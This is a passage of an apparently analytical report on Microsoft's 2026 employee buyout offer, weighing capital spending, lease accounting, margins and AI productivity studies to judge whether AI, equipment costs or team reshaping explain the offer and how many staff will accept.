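| 2024 | $55.7 billion | 23% | $44.5 billion |
| 2025 | $88.2 billion | 31% | $64.6 billion |
| 2026 | $145.3 billion | 44% | $115.9 billion |

The first column of figures, the headline measure, adds up the quarterly totals that Microsoft gives investors, and the last column comes from its yearly cash flow statements. From fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026, spending rose by 65% on the headline measure and by 79% in cash. Comparing the cash figure for fiscal 2025 with the headline figure for fiscal 2026 would give a misleading increase of 125%.

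Microsoft's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 was 2.6 times its fiscal 2024 level, while revenue grew by about 35% over the same period. Capital spending in fiscal 2026 was roughly $650,000 for each of the company's 223,000 employees.

### More of the money goes on chips

Microsoft opened 88 data centers in fiscal 2026, 31 of them in the last quarter, and told investors it was on track to roughly double its computing capacity in two years. It added another 24 in the quarter ending in September, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

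Microsoft calls the processors inside these buildings short-lived assets. They are mainly CPUs, the general-purpose chips in every server, and GPUs, which do most of the calculation for AI models. Hood said that about three quarters of the September quarter's capital expenditure went to short-lived assets. The share had been half in the same quarter a year earlier and about two thirds in each of the three quarters in between, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社).

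Converge Digest, a publication about computer networks and data centers, reported capital expenditure of $34.9 billion in the September quarter of 2025. Total spending rose by 30% over the next year, to $45.2 billion. Spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17.5 billion (half of the total) to $33.9 billion (three quarters), while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from about $17.5 billion to $11.3 billion.

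Some of the increase reflected higher prices rather than more computing power. In April, Hood estimated that costlier memory chips and other components would add about $25 billion to the year's spending, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Hood said in October that customer demand for computing capacity still exceeded supply. By the end of September, business customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of products and services that Microsoft had not yet delivered, 73% more than a year earlier. Much of that growth comes from OpenAI. In the June quarter, the contract total rose by 84%, but by only 25% without OpenAI. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power by May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

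On the July call, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Hood replied that chips have short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed, and that it could also delay construction. These steps would protect its future cash but would not reduce depreciation on chips already installed.

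### The $175 billion and $170 billion forecasts

Both figures are for calendar 2026, not fiscal 2027. Microsoft has not published a total for fiscal 2027.

The forecast began at $190 billion in April. In July, Hood said the company's investment plans for the calendar year were unchanged but that an accounting revision had lowered the figure to about $175 billion. From the start of fiscal 2027, Microsoft assumes that its data centers and office buildings will last 25 years instead of 15. Under US accounting rules, a lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the building's remaining life, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease on a new data center used to cover 100% of the building's assumed life and now covers 60%. It therefore becomes an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capital expenditure, even though the building and the rent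 are the same.

Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year again in October, to about $170 billion. In July Hood had forecast more than $50 billion of capital expenditure for the September quarter, but the actual figure was about $5 billion lower, and the forecast for the year fell by the same amount. She attributed the quarter's shortfall partly to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Microsoft still has to pay for that capacity when it arrives, so the spending appears to be postponed rather than cut.

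| Quarter of calendar 2026 | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| January to March | $31.9 billion |
| April to June | $41.0 billion |
| July to September | $45.2 billion |
| October to December (forecast) | More than $50 billion |
| Full year | About $170 billion |

For fiscal 2027, Hood has said only that capital expenditure will grow from the previous year's $145 billion. The first half should come to more than $95 billion. If the third and fourth quarters each matched the $50 billion expected in the second quarter, the year's total would be about $195 billion, but Microsoft has not committed to that pace.

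### From chips to profit

Since 2022, Microsoft has assumed that its servers last six years, up from four. Spreading the September quarter's $33.9 billion of short-lived assets over six years gives depreciation of about $5.7 billion a year, compared with $8.5 billion over four years.

That is the result of one quarter's purchases. If Microsoft bought the same amount every quarter for a year, it would add about $22.6 billion to yearly depreciation, equal to 15% of its fiscal 2026 operating income (profit after the costs of running the business but before interest and tax). Older servers would drop out of the accounts in the meantime but offset little of the increase, because Microsoft's capital spending five years ago was only $23 billion a year, according to *Microsoft is making room for machines* (Azhar, 2026). The full charge also takes time to appear, because depreciation starts only when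 a server goes into use.

Cost of revenue includes depreciation on servers used to provide services to customers. Gross profit is revenue minus cost of revenue, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Microsoft's gross margin fell to 67% in the June quarter, which the company attributed to growth in Azure, investment in AI infrastructure and heavier use of its products. Gross profit grew by 15%, more slowly than revenue, which grew by 18%.

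Operating expenses grew by only 10% in the same quarter, so the operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating income, rose slightly to 45% even though the gross margin fell.

The same thing appears to have happened in the September quarter. Revenue was $92.28 billion and operating income was $45.92 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), so total costs were $46.4 billion. In July, Microsoft had forecast $29.6 to $29.8 billion for cost of revenue and $16.8 to $16.9 billion for operating expenses. Actual costs were at the low end of the combined range, so the forecast is a good guide to the split between cost of revenue and operating expenses.

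| Out of every $100 of revenue | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $31 | $32 |
| Operating expenses | $20 | $18 |
| Operating income | $49 | $50 |

The 2026 costs in the table are the midpoints of Microsoft's forecast, and the 2025 costs are calculated from the growth rates it gave with that forecast. On these estimates, the gross margin fell from about 69% to 68%. Microsoft's operating margin still rose because its operating expenses grew much more slowly than its sales.

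Most of the payroll savings would appear in operating expenses, which also include some of Microsoft's AI spending. When the company's own researchers train a model, the cost of the servers they use is an operating expense, as are their salaries. If Hood wants operating expenses to grow by only 7% or 8%, and computing costs are growing faster than that, pay has to grow more slowly.

She does not expect the operating margin to keep rising. In July she forecast that it would fall by less than one percentage point in fiscal 2027, and in October she forecast a slight year-over-year fall for the December quarter.

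### Less free cash, but still some to spare

Microsoft's operations generated $55.4 billion in cash in the June quarter. The company paid $35.8 billion for property and equipment, which left $19.6 billion in free cash flow. In the September quarter, free cash flow was $18.6 billion, 27% less than a year earlier, according to 财联社.

Operating income rose 21% over the same period, but it does not yet reflect the full cost of the equipment Microsoft bought in 2026.

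Other large technology companies have less cash to spare. The free cash flow of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell from $24.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $9.1 billion a year later, and Meta's also turned negative. Hood expects Microsoft's free cash flow to stay positive throughout fiscal 2027. In the September quarter, Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, an amount it could have reduced if it had been short of money.

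The change in lease accounting will make later comparisons harder. Rent on an operating lease reduces Microsoft's operating cash flow, and therefore its free cash flow, whereas most of the payment on a finance lease falls outside free cash flow. As Microsoft classifies more of its new data center leases as operating leases, its reported capital expenditure and free cash flow will both be lower than they would have been under the old assumption.

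### What the departures would save

Microsoft does not publish its average cost per employee. According to its yearly pay disclosures, the median employee's total pay has recently been around $200,000 before benefits and payroll taxes, so $250,000 is a reasonable assumption for a rough calculation. That figure is probably too high for most staff in India and too low for senior engineers in the United States.

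The table applies that cost to three scenarios, in which 3%, 5% or 30% of the 60,000 eligible employees leave and Microsoft replaces none of them.

| People who leave | Yearly saving | Share of $170 billion in capital expenditure | Addition to operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | $0.45 billion | 0.3% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 3,000 | $0.75 billion | 0.4% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 18,000 | $4.5 billion | 2.6% | 1.4 percentage points |

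The last column divides the saving by fiscal 2026 revenue of $331.8 billion, as quoted in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue* (Tsai, 2026). Using the older $175 billion capital expenditure forecast barely changes the third column.

If 3,000 employees left, the 5% that Microsoft's spokesperson gave as an upper limit, the company would save less in a year than it takes in revenue in a day. Even at a cost of $350,000 per person, it would save $1.05 billion a year. Dismissing all 223,000 employees would save about $56 billion a year, a third of Microsoft's capital expenditure for 2026, so no plausible number of departures could pay for the data centers.

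The saving is larger relative to depreciation, which is the fairer comparison for a company concerned about profit. The $0.75 billion would cover about 13% of a year's depreciation on the chips bought in the September quarter. About 22,600 people would have to leave to cover all of it, and another 22,600 for each later quarter of similar spending.

Microsoft would save only six months of pay in fiscal 2027, or $375 million for 3,000 employees. If severance, continued health coverage and career support cost $75,000 per employee, or $225 million in total, the net saving that year would be $150 million, too little to notice in Microsoft's accounts. The full-year saving of $750 million would come in fiscal 2028.

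### Why a small saving can still matter

A saving equal to 0.4% of capital expenditure is compatible with KeyBanc's view, reported by Millward, that the offer protects margins. Such a saving can still move margins by a fraction of a point, and investors pay attention to changes of that size. Bramwell (2026), in *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake*, also wrote that Microsoft was trying to control its labor costs while avoiding layoffs.

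Microsoft's operating expenses were about $15.7 billion in the September quarter of 2025, and it forecast that they would grow 7% to 8% by the same quarter of 2026. The company would save about $190 million a quarter if 3,000 people left. If all of that came out of operating expenses, their growth would fall by about 1.2 percentage points. But some of the people who leave will have jobs counted in cost of revenue. Hood put about 60% of the spring program's expense in operating expenses, and the same split would lower their growth by about 0.7 points.

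KeyBanc's explanation is also stronger for all the 2026 programs together than for the October offer alone. About 2,600 people took retirement in the summer, and Microsoft cut 4,800 jobs in July. Another 3,000 departures would bring the total to about 10,400 and, at $250,000 each, the savings to $2.6 billion a year. That is 0.8 percentage points of margin, close to the largest fall that Hood forecast for fiscal 2027. She made her forecast after the retirements and the July cuts, so it probably already included those savings, and without them she might have forecast a bigger fall. But these estimates again assume that nobody was replaced, and Microsoft was hiring throughout.

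Microsoft's results show little sign of financial distress. Its *FY27 Q1* release reports that revenue rose by 19% in the September quarter and Azure revenue by 48%. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company gave Azure's revenue in dollars for the first time, at $33.17 billion, and that its shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading. Azhar disputes that Microsoft must cut staff to pay for data centers, and notes that its margins are the highest in its history.

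The claim that Microsoft needed the money is therefore wrong. The evidence against KeyBanc's claim is weaker, because a company with record margins can still want to protect them, especially when it knows that depreciation on the chips it bought this year will keep rising. Microsoft had an obvious reason to protect its margins in July, when its shares were low and investors were pressing it on costs, but by October its shares were at a record high. Unless Microsoft had planned the offer well before then, pressure from the stock market can only partly explain it.

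A stronger objection to the margin explanation is that Microsoft could have saved the same amount more cheaply by freezing hiring. If 5% of its employees resign or retire each year, a freeze would shrink the company by 3,000 people in about 14 weeks, without severance. But Microsoft couldn't choose which teams lost people, and the losses would include the security and data center teams it reportedly kept out of the offer. Paying people to leave makes more sense if Microsoft also cares which teams they leave.

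## Is AI replacing the workers, or is the money moving to equipment?

Microsoft has continued to hire and has redeployed staff, which suggests that it is reshaping its teams. It is also holding down staff costs while it buys equipment. AI is probably reducing the labor needed for some of its work, especially programming, but no public evidence shows that AI had taken over the jobs of the people who received the offer.

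### What each explanation predicts

| | AI replaces workers | Money goes to equipment instead of payroll | Microsoft reshapes its teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that get the offer | Those whose tasks AI can do | Many kinds of teams, wherever the company can manage with fewer people | Those whose work is shrinking or changing |
| Vacated jobs | Most stay empty | Most stay empty | Microsoft fills many, often in other teams or with different skills |
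| Output of the affected teams | Holds steady or rises | May fall, unless colleagues work harder | Falls in some teams and rises in others |
| Total headcount | Falls | Falls | Changes little |
| Capital spending | May or may not rise | Rises | May or may not rise |

To tell whether AI had replaced workers, we would need to know what happened to their work as well as whether their jobs were left unfilled. A company that only wanted to save money would leave the jobs unfilled too.

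Suppose a finance team of ten handles 5,000 invoices a month and two people accept the offer. If software now reads the invoices and the other eight still handle 5,000 in their normal hours, AI has replaced two workers. If the eight work evenings, or the team stops checking small invoices, Microsoft has saved two salaries, but AI has not replaced anyone. If Microsoft hires two analysts to plan data center budgets, it has moved the jobs to where it needs them more. Microsoft has not published this kind of detail about any team, so we rely on less direct evidence.

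### What Microsoft, economists and critics say

"We want the right talent in the right places," a Microsoft spokesperson told John, adding that the company wanted people who would help it innovate and move quickly. This describes reshaping the workforce, but a company that needed fewer people because of AI could say the same thing.

In July, Coleman denied that AI was replacing the jobs Microsoft cut, but her October memo did not mention AI. The omission is weak evidence either way. The October program eliminated no specific jobs, so she had less to explain. Saying that AI had allowed Microsoft to shrink its finance department would also advertise the AI tools it sells to other employers, but it would alarm Microsoft's own staff and perhaps its customers' staff.

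*For the First Time, Microsoft Is Offering Voluntary Retirement* (Small, 2026) reported in April that Microsoft claimed smaller teams could accomplish more with AI tools. That is compatible with Coleman's denial in July, because if eight people with AI can do what ten did before, the company needs two fewer people even though AI doesn't do anyone's whole job.

The outside economists John consulted largely agreed with Microsoft that the offer was not mainly about cutting headcount. Joseph Phillips, who had noted that Microsoft kept hiring during its layoffs, did not see the offer as a plan for major downsizing. Some economists did see it as part of a wider shift at large technology companies toward fewer workers and more equipment. Microsoft can be making that shift even if its headcount barely changes, because it is buying much more equipment per employee.

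Other coverage treated AI as the cause. *Microsoft offers 60,000 workers voluntary redundancy buyout option* (Collins, 2026) has a headline that continues "AI revolution could mean a quarter of its workforce can now leave". But allowing 60,000 people to leave does not mean Microsoft could manage without them.

Some critics of the technology industry suspect that companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Microsoft is a poor example because it denied that AI was the reason. It could still be making ordinary cost cuts, as Herrera suggests when he describes a company reducing headcount to save money while investing billions in data centers.

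One cost-cutting explanation is that Microsoft is still correcting its pandemic hiring, which the finance professor Joshua White blamed for the 2023 layoffs. Azhar disagrees, arguing that Microsoft has long since absorbed those recruits, after four years of layoffs without headcount growth. The offer is also open to people who joined long before the pandemic.

His argument is persuasive for the company as a whole, which had only 2,000 more employees in June 2026 than in June 2022 but two-thirds more revenue. He is less convincing when he argues that a company with record margins cannot have unproductive staff. Parts of Xbox had as many as 14 layers of management while Microsoft as a whole was making record profits.

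Azhar also rejects the claim that AI has already replaced the workers, answering "not-yet for AI". He thinks Microsoft has become more productive and is preparing for AI to make it much more so. That bet may be part of the company's thinking, but the October offer is a small bet because so few people are expected to accept it.

### Which explanation fits the team list

Finance and human resources, both reportedly in the program, fit all three explanations. They do a lot of routine document work that AI can help with. They also don't sell anything directly, so a company trying to save money might look for cuts there first. And their work changes when the teams they support change.

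Microsoft left marketing and commercial staff out of the offer, although they write advertisements, draft sales proposals and answer customers' questions, all tasks that generative AI handles well. If Microsoft had chosen teams by how much of their work AI could do, it would probably have included them. It may have excluded them because they bring in revenue, or because it had already cut and reorganized the commercial business in July.

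The offer excludes some data center staff, which fits the equipment explanation because Microsoft needs people to run the buildings it is spending so much on. The exclusion fits reshaping the workforce equally well. The offer also includes Copilot and CoreAI, which is harder to interpret. Programmers there may be among the heaviest users of AI coding tools, which would fit replacement, but Microsoft might also want different skills as its AI products change.

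Of the possible explanations, AI replacement fits the list of employees who may leave least well. This is only moderate evidence, because most of the list comes from anonymous sources and it doesn't show which jobs Microsoft will fill afterwards.

### Refilled jobs, redeployment and hiring

The first people to accept the offer will leave on 31 December, so Microsoft has not yet had to decide which of their jobs to fill. Hood's forecast that headcount would fall in fiscal 2027 suggests the company will leave some jobs empty, though she made that forecast six months before the offer.

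Microsoft's headcount in June 2027 will help show whether the company is reshaping its workforce or shrinking it. If 3,000 people accept the offer, about 10,400 will have left through the two voluntary programs and the July layoffs. If Microsoft replaced everyone who resigns in the ordinary way but none of these 10,400, it would have about 212,600 employees, before counting Xbox's remaining cuts. A headcount of 220,000 would mean that it had refilled about 7,400 of the jobs or created as many elsewhere, which would be good evidence of reshaping. A headcount near 212,600 would be consistent both with AI replacing workers and with Microsoft cutting jobs to pay for equipment.

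Microsoft redeployed almost 2% of its workforce into new jobs in the year to July 2026 and kept hiring throughout the layoffs, which suggests that it is reshaping its workforce.

Reshaping and AI can both explain the same change, however. Brad Smith said in July that coding was taking less of developers' time. If Microsoft therefore moved an engineer from writing code to installing AI systems for an insurer, it would be reshaping a team because AI had reduced the need for coding, and total headcount would not change.

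Microsoft does not appear to be paying for equipment mainly by shrinking its payroll. Capital expenditure rose from about $244,000 per employee in fiscal 2024 to about $652,000 in fiscal 2026. Headcount fell by only 2% over those two years, so nearly all of the increase came from buying more equipment. Payroll may even have grown, by about 4% in total if average pay rose by 3% a year.

A more accurate version of the equipment explanation is therefore that Microsoft is putting most of its growth into equipment while keeping its payroll roughly level. The October departures would probably save the equivalent of less than 1% of a year's capital expenditure, so they can help keep payroll level but hardly affect equipment spending.

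### How much of Microsoft's code AI writes

The best-known figure comes from Nadella, who estimated that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some Microsoft projects. A CNBC headline of 29 April 2025, cited in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), reported him as saying that AI wrote as much as 30% of Microsoft's code. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted the same spring that AI would write 95% of all code by 2030. Nadella's estimate was 18 months old when Microsoft made the offer, and the share was very probably higher by then because coding tools had improved so much.

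But AI's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the work, because programmers also decide what to build, find out why something failed and review colleagues' changes. If a programmer spends 40% of her week writing code, and AI writes 30% of that code without taking any of her time, it saves her 12% of the week. She may spend some of that time checking what the AI wrote.

Microsoft's own researchers have measured more directly how GitHub Copilot, the company's AI coding assistant, affects output. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) studied 16,223 software engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organization over 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. The researchers counted completed pull requests, which are packages of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review.

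The researchers compared each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks, so lasting differences in skill between engineers cannot explain the result. They also adjusted for the hours each engineer spent in code editors and web browsers, because people use Copilot more and finish more work in busy weeks.

| Copilot use in the week | Share of weeks | Pull requests compared with a week of no use |
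|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | |
| Low (1 to 41 interactions) | 22.6% | 21% more |
| Moderate (42 to 164) | 22.5% | 39% more |
| High (165 or more) | 22.4% | 41% more |

Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations. Engineers did not complete noticeably more pull requests in weeks when they used Microsoft's AI assistants in Word or Teams, so general enthusiasm for AI does not explain the gain. The increase was largest, at 70%, for changes that touched seven or more files, so engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the study was not randomized, and engineers may have used Copilot in weeks when they had easier tasks. All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the tool.

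If Copilot caused the whole difference, and engineers would otherwise have completed the same number of pull requests every week, the tool raised average output by about 23%. Microsoft could have got the same number of pull requests from about 18% fewer engineers. This estimate is the best evidence that AI could replace programmers at Microsoft.

Higher productivity would reduce the number of engineers a company needs only if it had a fixed amount of programming to do. Most software companies have more features to build and bugs to fix than their engineers have time for, so they can use the gain to produce more. The study also does not show which teams could manage with fewer people, and it is unclear from the public lists whether most Cloud+AI engineers were eligible for the October offer.

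### A company that doubled its programmers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses when its use of AI became much heavier. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

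Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, with most of the increase coming as developers gained experience with the tools. Other methods gave smaller estimates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

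By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Each developer's output rose far less than the tenfold increase that would be expected if AI had replaced 90% of the labor. This is a good reason not to treat Nadella's 30% as the share of programmers who are no longer needed.

The number of people writing code at the company also rose. Total pull requests more than tripled while the number per developer doubled, so roughly 50% more people must have been contributing. They included managers who had returned to programming, as well as any new staff.

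Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. Each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so the researchers found no sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

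AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Microsoft's Windows and Office are decades old, so teams that maintain them may gain less than teams building new products.

The tools also cost far less than the people using them. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026. At that rate, a year's use would cost about $10,000, roughly 4% of the $250,000 annual cost per employee assumed earlier. A company can therefore afford coding tools without dismissing programmers. However, Microsoft's own computing costs will differ, and the data centers it builds for customers cost vastly more.

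### Why more code may not mean fewer programmers

Much of the extra code never becomes finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared their output after the adoption. The table gives their estimates for successive generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

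| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready.

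The estimated elasticity of substitution between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. A higher number means extra AI output can more easily make up for less human effort. At zero, a company would need the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

For a simple illustration, let *X* be the amount of code AI supplies and *H* the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it. If both start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

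Output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output from 1 to 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26, because the people at the next stage cannot handle more. This example assumes equal weights, but with an elasticity this low, output would be limited whatever the weights.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. Developers were launching more new products in most of them, but total use of new products in their first three months had not increased. The study does not cover software made for businesses, which is much of what Microsoft sells. A 30% increase in releases is still large enough to let some companies employ fewer programmers. But estimates of how many programmers they can do without will be too high if they are based on the number of lines or pull requests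 AI writes, at least until AI also does more of the reviewing and releasing.

### Revenue per employee

Microsoft's revenue per employee has risen by two-thirds in four years. The figures below are the revenue in its annual reports divided by the number of employees it reported at the end of each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Employees in June | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $198.3 billion | 221,000 | $0.90 million |
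| 2023 | $211.9 billion | 221,000 | $0.96 million |
| 2024 | $245.1 billion | 228,000 | $1.08 million |
| 2025 | $281.7 billion | 228,000 | $1.24 million |
| 2026 | $331.8 billion | 223,000 | $1.49 million |

Millward, citing KeyBanc, puts Microsoft's revenue per employee at $1.5 million for fiscal 2026 and $1.1 million for fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2025 figure is too low and matches fiscal 2024 instead, so the increase in fiscal 2026 was about 20%, not the 36% that KeyBanc's figures imply. Azhar also found a gap of 20 percentage points between revenue growth and headcount growth in fiscal 2026, the widest on record.

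Millward concludes that Microsoft can do more with the same number of people or fewer. That is true of revenue, but it doesn't show whether AI did anyone's job. Job cuts contributed little to the increase in revenue per employee, which would still have reached $1.46 million if Microsoft had kept all 228,000 employees in fiscal 2026.

Most of Microsoft's recent revenue growth has come from Azure, a business that depends heavily on machines. In the September quarter of 2026, Microsoft's revenue was $14.7 billion higher than a year earlier, and Azure accounted for about $10.8 billion of that increase, or nearly three quarters.

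Suppose Microsoft opens a data center that employs 100 people and brings in $1 billion a year by renting out expensive servers. That is $10 million per new employee, which raises the company's average revenue per employee even though nobody has lost a job and AI hasn't taken over anyone's tasks. Price increases also raise the average, as does giving work to outside vendors, whose staff Microsoft does not count as its own.

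Revenue per employee could therefore rise whether AI is replacing workers, money is moving to equipment, or neither is happening. The rise shows that Microsoft can grow without adding staff. To show that AI was the reason, we would need to compare the output of teams doing similar work with and without AI.

### AI and employment in other companies

Research on the wider US labor market gives some idea of what it looks like when AI replaces workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect, and software development and customer service are among the more exposed.

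They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the companies in their sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The exposed group ended up about 19% smaller than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

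Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for differences in education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Exposed occupations were also following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026 and remained when they left out technology companies, so neither the rise in interest rates nor a slump in that industry easily explains it.

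Other studies have found less evidence that AI is reducing employment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used national survey data from June to August 2026 and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young workers who had no degree. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in a 14 October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

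These results can be consistent with the payroll study. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and becomes a shop manager is missing from the count of young programmers, but she is not unemployed. The payroll study is better at detecting changes in particular occupations, and it is cautious about what caused them.

Its most useful finding for understanding Microsoft is that the gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and much less from existing workers leaving. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found the same pattern inside companies that had adopted AI. Junior employment at those companies fell relative to senior employment, mainly because they slowed junior hiring.

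The October offer pays current employees to leave, including senior and long-serving staff. But if AI were affecting Microsoft as it appears to have affected other employers, we would expect the first change to be that the company recruits fewer graduates for jobs such as programming and customer support. Microsoft does not publish how many graduates it recruits, and that number could fall for years without a layoff or a buyout.

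## How many employees were expected to accept by December 2026

Microsoft forecast that fewer than 5% of eligible employees would accept, which is close to the take-up Google reported for a similar program in 2025. The forecast could still prove too low, particularly if many people at Xbox leave before its next layoffs.

### Microsoft's forecast

Microsoft gave its forecast in the first week of the offer. The spokesperson who gave John the figure based it on similar programs across the industry, which had acceptance rates of about 3% to 5%. Hood wrote in her quarterly memo to staff on 28 October that she expected "very few people" to accept "because of the growth opportunities here at Microsoft", according to Business Insider.

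Hood was writing to people who were deciding whether to leave, so her explanation was also an argument for staying. Microsoft had other reasons to prefer a low public estimate, since a high one might worry customers and the employees who would take over the work. But it needed a realistic estimate internally to budget for severance and plan for vacancies.

| Take-up | People who leave | Share of the 223,000 workforce |
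|---|---|---|
| 3% (low end of the industry range) | 1,800 | 0.8% |
| 5% (Microsoft's upper limit) | 3,000 | 1.3% |
| 10% (twice that limit) | 6,000 | 2.7% |
| 30% (as in the spring retirement program) | 18,000 | 8.1% |

Millward calculated the 18,000 figure on the day of the announcement by assuming that employees would respond as they had in the spring.

Ordinary turnover helps explain why an acceptance rate of 3% to 5% is plausible. If 10% of the eligible employees would resign in a normal year, about 3,000 would do so in the first half of 2027. If all of them took the severance instead, the acceptance rate would be 5%. With turnover of 5% a year, 1,500 people would accept, or 2.5%. Some of these people will not know in December that they will want to leave in May, but others who had no plans to resign may accept for the money.

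If most of those who accept would have left soon anyway, the offer will reduce Microsoft's headcount by less than the number of acceptances. In the 10% example, 3,000 people leave on 31 December, but by the end of June the company is no smaller than it would have been without the offer. Microsoft has paid severance for the departures to happen earlier and all at once.

### Why the spring rate is a poor guide

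The retirement program was open to employees who were unusually likely to want to leave, because its age-and-service rule meant that many were within a few years of retirement. An employee who already planned to stop working in 18 months would lose at most 18 months' pay by accepting, and nine months of severance would replace half of the base salary for that period. A 32-year-old who accepts the October offer still needs an income for about 30 more years.

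The spring offer also made leaving easier by extending health coverage, which the October package does not do in the same way. The spring coverage included dental and vision care and the employee's dependents, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*, so a 60-year-old could leave without a spouse on the same plan losing coverage.

The spring retirement program was also much smaller. About 8,750 people were eligible and roughly 2,600 have left, so about 6,100 turned it down. If about 40% of those work on teams in the October program, the same share as in the US workforce generally, they number around 2,450, or 4% of the 60,000. Even if 30% of them accepted now, after refusing a package that was more generous for most of them, only about 740 people would leave. For 18,000 people to accept, roughly 30% of everyone else would have to accept too,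 including people in their twenties with a year or two at the company.

The spring result shows that Microsoft employees will leave in large numbers when the terms suit them. We cannot tell how much of the 30% came from the better package and how much from the participants' ages, because Microsoft changed both at once.

### Google's take-up in 2025

Microsoft's spokesperson did not name the programs behind the 3% to 5% range, but Google had reported the same range in 2025. Fiona Cicconi, Google's chief people officer, told a staff meeting that 3% to 5% of employees in the US teams that received an offer had accepted, according to HCAMag's *Google cuts 35% of managers handling small teams*. HR Grapevine's *'Quite successful'* (2025) gives the figure as about 5%. Both articles cite the same CNBC report, so neither independently confirms the other.

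Google has repeated the offer in different parts of the company.

| Date | Who could accept |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | US staff in Platforms and Devices, which makes Android, Chrome and Pixel phones |
| June 2025 | US staff in search and advertising, central engineering, marketing, communications and research |
| October 2025 | YouTube staff |
| February 2026 | Staff in the business organization, except customer sales teams and others who deal with customers |
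| November 2026 | Staff in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland |

Platforms and Devices had more than 25,000 employees and the search and advertising unit about 20,000, according to Outlook Business' *Google Offers ‘Voluntary Exit’ to Employees Across Teams to Reduce Workforce*. If all 45,000 had been eligible, a take-up of 3% to 5% would have meant 1,350 to 2,250 departures. The actual number from these two units was probably lower, because only US staff could accept. Cicconi's figure dates from the summer of 2025, so it covers only the first two rounds.

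Google's program resembles Microsoft's October offer much more closely than the spring retirement program does. Google selected employees by team rather than by age and paid severance to those who resigned. Business Standard (2026) reports that Google's February 2026 round left out the large US customer sales teams, much as Microsoft reportedly left out its commercial business.

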